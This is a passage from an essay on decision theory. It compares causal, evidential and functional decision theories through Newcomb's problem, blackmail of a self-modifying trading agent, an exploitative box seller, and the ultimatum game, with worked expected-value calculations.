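An FDT agent therefore pays, and is $399,300 better off than a CDT agent. It would still pay if the driver's predictions were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

The same figures show why the commitment is not quite a substitute for a contract that the driver trusts completely. With such a contract, the agent would always get the lift and would lose only $1,000. Even an FDT agent should be willing to pay up to $299,700 for the contract with the 70% driver, and up to $9,990 with the 99% driver. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents have no need of binding precommitments, which is true with perfect predictors but only roughly true with good ones.

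MacDermott and colleagues show that an ordinary decision procedure needs two changes to act as it would have bound itself to act. The agent must choose a whole decision rule, meaning a plan for how to respond to each thing it might observe, and it must choose that rule without treating its present observations as given. The first change alone achieves nothing in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent that can see the million, and compares rules on the assumption that the million is there, will prefer the rule that takes both boxes. It has to assess each rule as it would have before it looked, when the rule could still affect what it would see.

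An agent can make both changes and keep CDT's physical notion of causation. If R is the decision rule, it picks the rule *r* with the highest

E[ U | do(R = *r*) ]

MacDermott and colleagues call this updateless CDT. It matches FDT in both versions of Newcomb's problem, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a copy |
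|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The copy matters because it already exists. Physically changing the rule in one machine does not change it in another, so an updateless CDT agent expects its copy to carry on as before. An FDT agent treats both rules as the output of one computation.

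### Is CDT with precommitment enough?

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and binds itself whenever it foresees a predictor gets the million in Newcomb's problem and the ride out of the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker. If it foresaw everything, there would be little practical reason to build any other kind of agent. It loses out when a predictor learned about it before it could bind itself, when copies of it already exist, and when the drawbacks of binding itself outweigh the benefits.

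Another advantage of this approach over FDT is that people know how to find out what it requires. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would show this for updateless CDT. One would randomly assign decision rules to agents similar to one's own and record how well each rule does. The predictor would respond to the assigned rules, so the results would reflect her behaviour. Nobody has devised an equivalent experiment for the logical dependence that FDT relies on.

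Yudkowsky and Soares considered a way around the difficulty, in which an agent asks how it would have fared with each of several other decision functions and then imitates the best. But the predictor studied the function the agent actually has. To evaluate another function, the agent would have to imagine the predictor making her forecast as though its actual function behaved like the other one, which is the kind of logical supposition it was trying to avoid. An agent that changes its code at seven avoids this problem because the predictor reads the new code at eight.

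In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn (2012) argues that a causal agent can take one box without rewriting itself, although he had defended taking both since 1976. He argues that the usual diagrams of Newcomb's problem leave out the decision, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the act. If the agent decides after the prediction, it should take both boxes. But if the decision comes first and influences the predictor, it causes both the prediction and the act, so deciding to take one box causes the million to be there. Spohn regards this conclusion as part of CDT because all the arrows in his diagram are ordinary causal arrows.

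Spohn illustrates the point with a variation on the smoking story. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, someone with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer, it would be better not to have it, even though smoking was harmless. In the toxin puzzle, the woman must be decided before midnight, and Spohn thinks that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. She decides to drink because the decision brings the money, and the next day she drinks without reconsidering.

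Spohn admits that the account fits the toxin puzzle better than it fits Newcomb's problem. The billionaire in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but Newcomb's agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that such an agent may have been committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered it. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) objects that this conflicts with the common-sense view that people can reconsider an opinion and reach a quite different one.

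Neal's objection is weaker for a program, whose code at eight may already fix what it will choose at ten. But if that code contains the standard CDT formula, the program will take both boxes, because at ten the formula compares acts while holding the forecast constant. To get Spohn's result, a programmer would have to make the agent treat its decision as something that influenced the forecast, which is close to updateless CDT. Building such an agent before the predictor arrives is reasonable, but that gives an ordinary causal agent no reason to change itself at nine.

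Neal defends CDT. He describes how a predictor could exploit statistical patterns in human behaviour using only today's technology, and argues that people facing her should take both boxes. This is consistent with the case for an edit at seven, because Neal insists that participants have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. He requires this because their earlier deliberation might causally influence her.

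Neal thinks that nobody could predict people almost perfectly without simulating their thoughts, and that a participant would then be unable to tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to fill the real one. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares only about what the real participant wins, then under CDT taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both. A causal agent in this position does not need to rewrite itself, and it can take one box even if it first hears of the problem at nine. Neal adds that if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, the best choice may be to pick at random.

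This helps only an agent that cannot tell whether it is in the simulation. A program that could recognise the simulation, perhaps from a clock showing the wrong time, would take both boxes whenever it knew that it was real. An accurate predictor also may not need to simulate the program. If she reads a line of code that makes the program take one box, she can be certain of the outcome without running it. A causal agent facing such a predictor still has to rewrite itself before she makes her prediction.

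Even a causal agent that always made its edits in time would be following a theory that recommends its own abandonment. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this, and consider it rational to change one's method for future predictors while still reasoning causally about predictions already made, even though the two policies are inconsistent over time. Schwarz finds a related inconsistency in a variant of Newcomb's problem with a coin toss and a later bet, where an attractive form of CDT endorses a plan that it would not be rational to carry out.

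Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they would rather keep the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses. They say that a theory which implies its followers should abandon it as soon as possible may deserve credit for revealing its own flaws, but is not a strong candidate for the correct theory of rational choice.

Burgess and Joyce could answer, as Parfit did about the man with the drug, that good advice can lead to a bad choice. Becoming a one-boxer at seven is good advice, but it does not follow that taking one box at ten is a good choice. The alphabetical predictor also helps their case, since any theory on which results matter would recommend abandoning it if she offered enough money. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that CDT recommends its own abandonment even in fair problems, whereas they know of no fair problem in which FDT does. That is a good reason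 to prefer FDT when building an agent, but it is less clear that it settles which acts are rational, because a causal theorist need not accept that a correct theory must always recommend itself.

Part of the trouble is that the two sides measure success differently. The biostatistician Arvid Sjölander complains that writers on decision theory often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), he proposes imagining an intervention, perhaps through education, that makes a whole population follow a given theory, and measuring how well people then do. He argues that, under certain assumptions, the best theory by this standard has each agent choose the act from which it estimates it would personally gain the most.

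In Newcomb's problem, the result of such an intervention should depend on its timing. If schools taught everyone to take one box before the predictor examined them, she would fill nearly all the boxes. If schools taught this after she had filled the boxes, and she had not foreseen the lessons, each pupil would lose $1,000.

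## A blackmailer who has read the agent's original code

When an agent changes its decision theory, other people's copies of its old code stay the same. Soares and Fallenstein present two blackmail problems that show how useful such a copy can be.

The simpler problem, counterfactual blackmail, concerns an artificial agent that has grown rich trading on the stock market. A researcher with a reputation for honesty gets hold of its code and can predict perfectly what it will do. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring her $100 million. She is very risk-averse, so she will release it only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

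A causal agent that finds the virus already released pays, because paying loses it $100 million and refusing would lose it $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus. She would never have threatened an agent that was certain to refuse, and such an agent would have lost nothing. If the causal agent knew beforehand that she was about to take its code, it would rewrite itself to refuse, for the same reason that it would rewrite itself before Newcomb's predictor read its code.

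### When the copy is older than the change

In retro blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original code, from before it made any changes to itself. The agent can rewrite itself after she takes the code but before she decides about the virus. Both of them know this, and her forecast allows for a possible rewrite. Suppose she takes the code on Monday. The agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday, she makes her forecast on Wednesday, and any demand arrives on Thursday.

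The agent would do best if its program used Tuesday's chance to make itself refuse. The researcher could work this out from the original code and would leave the agent alone. But a causal agent does not use the chance.

On Tuesday the agent considers a patch that would make it refuse. The researcher will base her forecast on the Monday copy, in effect by working out what that copy would do given the same opportunity. Nothing the agent does on Tuesday can physically affect the copy, so it treats the copy's decision as separate from its own. If the copy would install the patch, the researcher will expect a refusal and won't release the virus, so the agent gains nothing by patching itself too. If the copy would not install the patch, she will release the virus whatever the agent does, and a patched agent will lose $150 million on Thursday instead of $100 million. The agent therefore declines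 the patch, which would either make no difference or cost it $50 million.

The copy runs the same code and reaches the same conclusion. The researcher sees this on Wednesday and releases the virus. On Thursday the agent pays, because paying is now $50 million cheaper than refusing.

Warning the agent earlier would not help. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it would decline the patch even before the researcher had the code, because she will obtain the original version, which no later edit can change.

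The agent might spend money to avoid the patch. If it assigns probability *p* to its copy declining, the patch costs it *p* × $50 million on average. An agent that put *p* at 10% would pay up to $5 million to stop its designers from installing the patch. Soares and Fallenstein give the extreme case, in which the agent is certain that its copy would decline. It would then pay $49 million, because it would still expect to be $1 million better off.

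Any successor that the agent would choose to install would also pay. Son-of-CDT pays because it treats a forecast as settled if the information behind it is older than the rewrite. Updateless CDT refuses in the simpler problem, where its rule affects the code that the researcher reads, but it pays in retro blackmail because its rule has no physical influence on a copy of the original code.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to let the machine choose its own decision theory. An intelligent program would have reason to find and fix flaws in how it makes decisions, but only those it recognises as flaws. Soares and Fallenstein argue that to determine which act is best, an agent needs both preferences and a method for working out what would happen if it acted differently. They call the two together its "optimization target". A causal agent can get better at pursuing its target, but the patch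 against retro blackmail is a mistake by the standard of that target.

### The evidential agent

Soares and Fallenstein state in a single sentence that EDT is unstable under self-modification in a similar way and for similar reasons. They do not work this out for retro blackmail, where the result depends on when the evidential agent can modify itself.

On Tuesday an evidential agent would probably install the patch. Its choice is strong evidence of what a copy with the same code would choose, so installing the patch would be evidence that the researcher will expect a refusal. (If the agent were already certain what its copy would do, its choice would give it no further evidence.) If its only chance to install the patch comes on Thursday, after she has released the virus, installing it would lose the agent $150 million instead of $100 million, so it declines the patch and pays.

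An evidential agent can also turn down a commitment because the commitment itself would be bad news. This happens in Evidential Blackmail, an earlier version of the termite letter, which Soares and Fallenstein do work through. The trading program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out the truth and asks for $100 million on the same terms as the termite letter. An agent that pays hears from her whenever there is no scandal, so its average loss is

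0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

An agent that refuses hears from her only when there is a scandal, and loses

0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Before any message arrives, an evidential agent can compare these figures and would bind itself to refuse, because doing so at that point is no evidence about the scandal. After the message arrives, a commitment to refuse would be proof that the scandal is real, so the agent declines to commit and pays. Some defenders of EDT hold that an agent with enough self-knowledge would stop choosing acts merely because they are good news, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent pays here even if it knows itself perfectly.

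### Refusing as a policy

An agent can avoid retro blackmail, even if it never gets a chance to rewrite itself, by treating its own choice and the copy's choice as a single choice. Soares and Fallenstein demonstrate this with updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Their version searches for mathematical proofs about the outcome of each policy.

The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, in millions of dollars: 0 if the researcher leaves it alone, −100 if she threatens it and it pays, and −150 if she threatens it and it refuses. It starts with 0 and looks for a proof that some policy leads to that outcome. It finds none for paying, since the researcher would threaten an agent that pays. It then considers refusing. If its algorithm refuses, the copy that the researcher studies refuses as well, so she keeps the virus to herself and the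 outcome is 0. This proves that refusing leads to the best outcome, so the agent refuses.

Nobody could run this procedure in full, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists, which no computer can determine in every case. It also works badly where chance is involved, since there may be no proof that a policy leads to any particular outcome. An agent facing a fallible blackmailer has to compare the average outcomes of its policies instead.

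### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares do this for a smaller threat, which they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if published. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day, and she cannot stop the program herself. Suppose she always threatens agents that pay, and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of those that refuse. Refusing then costs an average of $900, compared with $1,000 for paying, so an FDT agent refuses. It refuses even after it receives the blackmail letter and knows that she has made one of her rare mistakes. If her error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost an average of $1,100 and the agent would pay.

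In retro blackmail the demand is two thirds of the damage, so refusing is worthwhile even against a much less accurate predictor. Suppose the researcher's forecast is right with probability *q*, whether the agent pays or refuses, and she releases the virus whenever she expects payment. An agent that pays loses *q* × $100 million on average, and one that refuses loses (1 − *q*) × $150 million.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Average loss if the agent pays | Average loss if it refuses |
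|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $0 |
| 99% | $99 million | $1.5 million |
| 90% | $90 million | $15 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $75 million |

Refusing is the better policy whenever the researcher is right more than 60% of the time. Her own potential losses also give refusers some protection, because she gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses. Even if she were indifferent to risk, she would need to be more than 60% sure of payment before making the threat.

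More generally, refusing does better when (1 − *q*)/*q* is smaller than the demand divided by the damage. Refusing is therefore hardest to justify when the threatened damage is large and the demand is small.

### Schwarz's dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses such a demand to argue against refusing. A person has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if exposed, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely reliably, but not infallibly. The victim is certain that she will never be in this position again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. He does not see why it matters that people who refuse seldom receive such demands, because she has already received hers and can no longer choose to avoid it.

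The usual reply is that a policy of refusing determines how often demands arrive. In the LessWrong discussion *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a contributor named dxu argues that in some problems, what a person would do in a situation matters as much as what she actually does, even if the situation never arises. On this view, the person considering the demand may be only a hypothetical victim in the blackmailer's forecast, and refusing makes this likely. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He understands the argument but does not think it is relevant to rational choice.

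Schwarz agrees that people known to follow FDT are less likely to face blackmail, and that an engineer choosing a decision rule for an agent's whole lifetime should take this into account. But he prefers to test a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. By that test, a causal agent does far better than a functional agent once each has received the demand.

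The $1 demand makes the disagreement look larger than it is. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million. If she mistakenly threatened one in 10,000, refusers would lose $100 on average and payers about $1, so an FDT agent would pay, as Schwarz recommends. If she threatened only one in ten million, an FDT agent would refuse, accepting a tiny risk of ruin to save about 90 cents on average.

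Schwarz could make the same objection to refusing a demand for $100 million, where the policy saves far more. The reply is convincing as advice to someone building an agent, who chooses before any blackmailer makes a forecast. It is much less convincing as advice to a person who has already received the demand, because she would have to accept ruin for the sake of savings in cases she knows are not hers. Schwarz says that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

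He also suggests making a causal agent refuse by giving it such strong pride that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit. In retro blackmail, the agent would need to value its revenge at more than $50 million. If its pride was part of the original code, the researcher would find it and leave the agent alone. But a causal agent without pride would not acquire it on Tuesday, for the same reason that it declines the patch. A proud agent would also refuse demands from people who cannot predict it, and would suffer the damage each time.

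### An afternoon that someone else has copied

Even a short change of decision theory can harm an agent later if someone has a copy of its code from that period. Suppose an FDT agent adopts CDT at noon, for a task that CDT handles well, and changes back at six. The researcher copies its code at three o'clock, and a week later she considers releasing her virus.

If the copy includes the timer that restores FDT, she can see that the agent will have changed back, and she leaves it alone. But the timer may be on another machine, or the designers may decide when to end the switch. In either case, the copy looks like an ordinary causal agent that will pay, and she releases the virus.

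The agent still pays the $100 million after returning to FDT. An FDT agent refuses a demand when the blackmailer's forecast depends on what its own procedure outputs. Here the forecast came from a causal program, and the researcher would have made the same one whatever FDT recommended, so the agent gains nothing by refusing. A simpler agent that never paid anyone would lose $150 million. The FDT agent would refuse if the researcher knew that it had changed back and used the old copy only because she expected it to reason this way and pay. Her threat would then depend on what FDT recommends.

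The expected cost of such a copy is the chance that somebody makes one, multiplied by the number of demands it leads to and the loss from each. If there is a 1% chance that somebody copies the agent during the afternoon, and the copy would lead to one $100 million demand a year for five years, the expected cost is

0.01 × 5 × $100 million = $5 million

Cutting the afternoon in half might halve the chance that somebody makes a copy, but it would not shorten the five years. It would not even reduce the chance if the copying happened at a fixed time, such as during a daily backup.

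Records of behaviour can be misleading in the same way. A blackmailer who cannot read code, but has seen the agent pay someone at three o'clock, may conclude that it usually pays. A record of that payment does not include the timer, so she cannot learn from it that the agent has changed back.

The agent can limit the damage by letting outsiders inspect its present code. The researcher would lose $150 million if the agent refused, so she has good reason to check that her copy is up to date. A blackmailer who loses nothing when a threat fails has less reason to check.

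Permanently repairing an agent may also fail to deter a blackmailer who has only its old code. Suppose the designers notice that their causal agent pays blackmailers, and replace its decision procedure with FDT. Anyone who reads the new code will expect the agent to refuse. But a blackmailer who has only the old code, and finds no hint in it that the designers would step in, will still expect payment and make her threat. It would have been better to install FDT before anyone outside had a copy.

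## A seller who can predict a causal agent's purchases

Once the virus is loose, a blackmailed agent loses money whatever it does. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal agent makes a purchase that loses money on average, even though it could decline and lose nothing.

In the case called Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes, and a buyer may buy one of them for $1 or buy neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected it not to buy. If she expected it to buy the first box, only the second contains money, and if she expected it to buy nothing, both do. The buyer and the seller agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer cares only about its average winnings and has no coin or other source of randomness that she cannot predict.

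### Two ways to value the same box

The box that the buyer purchases holds $3 only if the seller made a mistake, which happens 25% of the time. The buyer's average result is therefore

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent values both boxes this way and buys nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect agents that use FDT or Spohn's version of causal reasoning to buy nothing either, since these theories also treat the prediction as depending on how the agent decides.

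A CDT agent treats yesterday's prediction as settled. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted the first or the second box, and *p*₀ its probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box holds money with probability *p*₂ + *p*₀, and the second with probability *p*₁ + *p*₀. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, these two sums together come to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1. At least one box must therefore have an even chance or better of holding $3, and the causal agent values that box at no less than

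0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The agent therefore buys a box. This argument works whatever the agent believes about the prediction, so experience does not stop it from buying. After a hundred losses it may be very sure that the seller predicts well, but as long as it thinks at least one box holds money, one of them will look worth buying.

As soon as the agent has paid, it treats its purchase like any other fact about the world. The purchase is good evidence that the box is empty, so the agent now values the box at 75 cents and regrets buying it. It could have foreseen this regret, but CDT does not recommend acting on the forecast.

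Causal theorists blame their smaller winnings in Newcomb's problem on its set-up. That reply is harder to give here because the buyer could have kept its dollar. The seller also has a profit motive, since anyone who can predict a causal agent can make money by selling it boxes. Newcomb's predictor has no such motive because it only gives money away.

The problem can also arise without boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the offer is structured much like rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opponent pays the agent $11 when the agent wins and collects $10 when it loses. If she predicts its throws well enough to win 40% of the rounds and lose 30%, the agent loses an average of 70 cents a round. But each throw beats one of the opponent's possible throws and loses to another, so whatever the agent believes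 about her next throw, its causal values for rock, paper and scissors add up to $11 − $10 = $1. At least one throw must therefore have a causal value of 33 cents or more, so a causal agent keeps playing.

### Paying to avoid an offer it could refuse

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case so that the agent is certain to lose. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the agent that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if it pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether the agent will pay, and the agent cannot commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

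On Monday, a causal agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday and that the box will probably be empty. It reasons about this purchase as an onlooker would and expects to lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20. It could have turned down both offers for free. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many regard accepting one as a sign of irrationality.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent using EDT on Monday would also pay if it knew that it would use CDT on Tuesday. An agent scheduled to switch temporarily to CDT can therefore start losing money before the switch. It would do better to postpone the switch, if it can, or to keep its original theory for purchases of this kind.

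A causal theorist might say that people often see a choice differently at different times, and that this need not be a fault. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence for Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent stops wanting to be bound once it can no longer influence the prediction. But they argue that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made the prediction the day before offering to cancel. The agent's view changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

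The same difference affects what the agent would pay for a precommitment. If somebody offered on Monday to bind it to buying nothing, it should be willing to pay up to $0.25, even though the seller has already made her prediction. But if the agent could choose what to bind itself to, it would choose to buy a box. Binding itself to buy a particular box is a present act, so on Monday it uses the causal formula, and one of the boxes again looks worth at least $0.50. Since it expects to lose $0.25 if it stays unbound, it would pay $0.75 to commit itself to buying that box. If the seller had predicted this as accurately as usual, the agent would lose $1 on average, including the fee.

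Before Sunday, while a commitment could still affect the prediction, the agent would sensibly bind itself to buy nothing, and would pay up to $0.25 to do so.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a version of CDT that on Tuesday follows whatever plan it would have committed to on Monday. This agent does not pay the $0.20, because planning to buy nothing is better than planning to pay for a cancellation. It still buys a box when it has only one decision to make. Its choices can also depend on trivial details. If someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has a brain scan on Friday and faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday, he may take one box under this rule, but only because he had the peppermint decision to make before the scan. If a man's wife, who shares his beliefs and bank account, receives Monday's offer in his place, it is unclear whether she would still pay under this rule.

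### What a period under CDT could cost

An FDT agent that adopts CDT for a limited period and meets *n* of these offers before it changes back loses *n* × $0.25 on average. If it can cancel every offer in advance, it loses exactly *n* × $0.20 instead. These figures are illustrative, since they depend on the prices in the example and on how well the seller predicts.

If the seller is right with probability *q*, a box bought for $1 holds $3 with probability 1 − *q*, so the buyer loses 3*q* − 2 dollars on average. This loss is zero when *q* is 2/3. When *q* is lower, the buyer profits on average, and an EDT agent would also buy a box.

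But the seller can choose the prize. A causal agent will buy a $1 box whenever the prize is more than $2, since it believes one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of being full. If the prize is just above $2, the agent loses almost 2*q* − 1 dollars on average.

| Accuracy of the prediction | Average result with a $3 prize | Average result with a prize just above $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Loses $1.00 | Loses $1.00 |
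| 90% | Loses $0.70 | Loses about $0.80 |
| 75% | Loses $0.25 | Loses about $0.50 |
| 66.7% | Breaks even | Loses about $0.33 |
| 60% | Gains $0.20 | Loses about $0.20 |
| 50% | Gains $0.50 | Breaks even |

A seller who sets the prize well can therefore profit from any accuracy above 50%, the rate she would get by guessing at random which of the two boxes the agent will buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a causal agent is safe only if it is completely unpredictable.

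A loss of $0.25 per offer is small, but a program may receive offers very quickly. At one offer per second, it would lose an average of $900 in an hour. If each box cost $1,000 and the prize were $3,000, it would lose an average of $900,000 in the same time. A person who is a causal agent might never meet such a seller, but a trading program could meet thousands in an afternoon if sellers learned how it makes decisions.

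### Can the buyer be unpredictable?

Some causal theorists doubt that anyone could predict a person who was trying to outwit the predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond by citing an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against human visitors by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. Prediction is much more clearly possible when the buyer is a deterministic program whose source code the seller has, because she can run it. It would be odd if CDT, as a theory of choice, required agents to be unpredictable, because then no such program could follow it.

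Neal raises a related doubt about Newcomb insurance, a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A participant chooses one box or two, with $100 in the opaque box if the predictor expected one and nothing in the other box, and must then bet on whether the prediction was right. Taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong pays $75 whatever the predictor expected, and taking both and betting that it was right pays $25. Yet a causal agent that believes the predictor is more than 75% accurate will bet that the prediction was right after either choice. Neal argues that, without simulating the participants' thoughts, nobody could set up the bet so that people who know how their own deliberation went, with all its changes of mind, should still believe the advertised accuracy. This doubt is reasonable for people, but it hardly applies to a program, because a seller with its code can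 follow its deliberation step by step.

A coin would help the buyer much more. If the seller cannot predict how it will land, the buyer can use it to choose a box and will find $3 at least half the time, for an average gain of $0.50 or more. The buyer would then do better than an EDT agent that bought nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that ordinary CDT never requires an agent to toss the coin. Tossing it is at best as good as buying whichever box looks better, so an agent that breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT. If the seller always left an extra cent in the first box, there might not even be a tie.

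The seller could also punish randomising. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, the plan may fail, because the agent may suspect that the boxes are empty and keep its dollar. So Oesterheld and Conitzer let her observe the toss and remove the money afterwards. Tossing the coin now causes the boxes to be empty, so a causal agent avoids it, and the original argument applies again. The problem is arguably still fair, because tossing a coin is something the agent does, and many real opponents treat people differently when they see them doing it.

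*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a seller who predicts the agent's choice by running a copy of the agent. If the agent and the copy can randomise independently, the best plan is to pick a box at random, but the plan fails if they can't. Many programs compute their random numbers from a starting value, and a copy with the same starting value would pick the same box. The agent would then find its box empty every time and lose the full dollar.

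### Deliberating until beliefs settle

The causal argument for buying uses the beliefs the agent had before it began to choose. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends a form of CDT that requires an option to look best at the moment of choice. No option in Adversarial Offer meets this requirement. As the agent leans towards buying the first box, it starts to believe that the seller predicted this and put the money in the second box. If it leans towards buying nothing, it starts to believe that both boxes are full.

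Schwarz concludes that the agent should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the agent's indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT agent, and has no reason to pay the $0.20. If she can foresee it, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks that not buying still looks better than buying, though he can understand the view that the rules of rationality give no verdict here. He finds no appeal in the claim that buying a box is right. An agent that knew it was inclined to buy one anyway might sensibly pay on Monday to avoid the temptation.

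That is a good answer for an agent whose indecision ends in a way nobody can predict. But a program's tie-breaking rule is usually written in its code.

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) sets out this kind of deliberation step by step. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option, becomes somewhat more confident that it will take the best one, revises its beliefs about the prediction accordingly, and repeats the process until nothing changes. Solomon applies this to the Frustrater, a similar puzzle by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which the agent chooses between box A, box B, and an envelope containing $40. The predictor puts $100 in A if she expects the agent to take B, $100 in B if she expects A, and $50 in each if she expects the envelope. At least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, so the agent's confidence that it will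 take the envelope falls to zero. In Adversarial Offer, the same process would leave the agent sure that it will buy a box and equally confident in each of the two.

Solomon suggests that people who favour the envelope are simply risk-averse, and that a causal agent can be risk-averse too. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a risk-averse agent gives less weight to its chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for instance by squaring the probability. If such an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected it to take the envelope and a 25% chance for each box, it values either box at $31.25 and takes the $40.

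An agent with this attitude could also turn down the seller's boxes. It would value an even chance of $3 at 0.5² × $3 = $0.75, which is less than the price. But as it became sure that it would refuse, it would also become at least 75% sure that each box was full. It would then value each box at 0.75² × $3 = $1.69, and buying would look attractive again. Solomon likewise grants that whether a risk-averse causal agent takes the envelope depends on what it believes. Risk aversion lets the agent refuse at some points in its deliberation, but doesn't guarantee that it will refuse in the end.

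Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a more dependable fix, in which the agent considers several sets of probabilities instead of settling on one. These include one set in which the first box is probably empty and another in which the second box is. If the agent judges each option by the least favourable set, neither box is worth $1, so it buys nothing. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better than taking one under every set. Anyone who plans to have an agent use CDT temporarily could use this version to avoid the seller's trap, though the agent might also pass up some good purchases.

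### A weakness that ordinary tasks do not reveal

Some causal theorists might reply that CDT was never meant for sellers like this one, so the example is an unfair test. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. They also want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents such as computer programs.

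The reply has some merit for an agent that will only do ordinary shopping. CDT and FDT recommend the same purchases there, so ordinary use would not reveal the weakness. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that such weaknesses are dangerous for this reason. His "Achilles Heel hypothesis" is that even a highly intelligent and successful system can have a decision-making flaw that leads it to make obviously bad choices when an adversary sets up the right situation. He defines an Achilles heel as a flaw that designers or training can introduce, that persists over time, and that causes failures in rare situations but little or no harm in typical ones.

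One of his examples is a version of the seller's game in which the seller predicts perfectly. She puts a loss of $1 in the box she expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. A causal agent keeps playing and loses $1 every round.

Casper also suggests how a system might acquire CDT without anyone intending it. A system that learns only from what happened to it will tend towards EDT, because in its experience taking only one of Newcomb's boxes goes with getting the million. One that also compares its winnings with what the other choice would have earned will tend towards CDT, because taking both boxes always earns more in that comparison. These are arguments about learning methods, and Casper did not train a system to test them. He adds that people might use some such weaknesses to keep a dangerous system under control.

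CDT clearly has the last two of Casper's properties: it causes failures only rarely, and it does not affect everyday performance. It is less clear whether CDT would persist in an agent that can rewrite itself. Such an agent would remove the weakness if it learned of the seller before she collected her information, but it might never look for the weakness if its ordinary purchases were going well.

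A temporary switch to CDT could therefore pass every routine check and still be expensive. The number of offers in the calculation above depends on sellers, who choose whom to approach. It may be zero if nobody knows about the switch, but a seller who finds out has reason to make as many offers as she can before the agent changes back.

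## A causal agent built for one task meets a hard bargainer

A hard bargainer needs to know much less about a causal agent than the seller of boxes, who has to predict which box it will buy. She only needs to know that the agent will accept her terms if refusing would leave it worse off. In 2018 Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen argued on Facebook about how much this weakness matters. Cohen thought that if people built a superintelligent causal agent with the right goals, the chance of a good outcome for humanity was above 99%. He shared most of Yudkowsky's other views about the dangers of AI, and wanted to know why anyone expected this agent to fail. He thought that if there was no good reason, researchers should move some of their effort from decision theory to other unsolved problems. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the ultimatum game.

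### Ten dollars to divide

Two players have $10 to divide, and they play only once. The proposer offers a split, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

A causal responder accepts any offer of a cent or more, because refusing would get it nothing. A proposer who knows this offers one cent and keeps $9.99. A causal proposer also gets only one cent if the responder has credibly committed herself to refusing anything below $9.99, perhaps by leaving the decision to a program whose code anyone can read. It treats her commitment as a fact it cannot change, and any lower offer would earn it nothing, so it offers $9.99. In either role it gets $4.99 less than it would from an even split.

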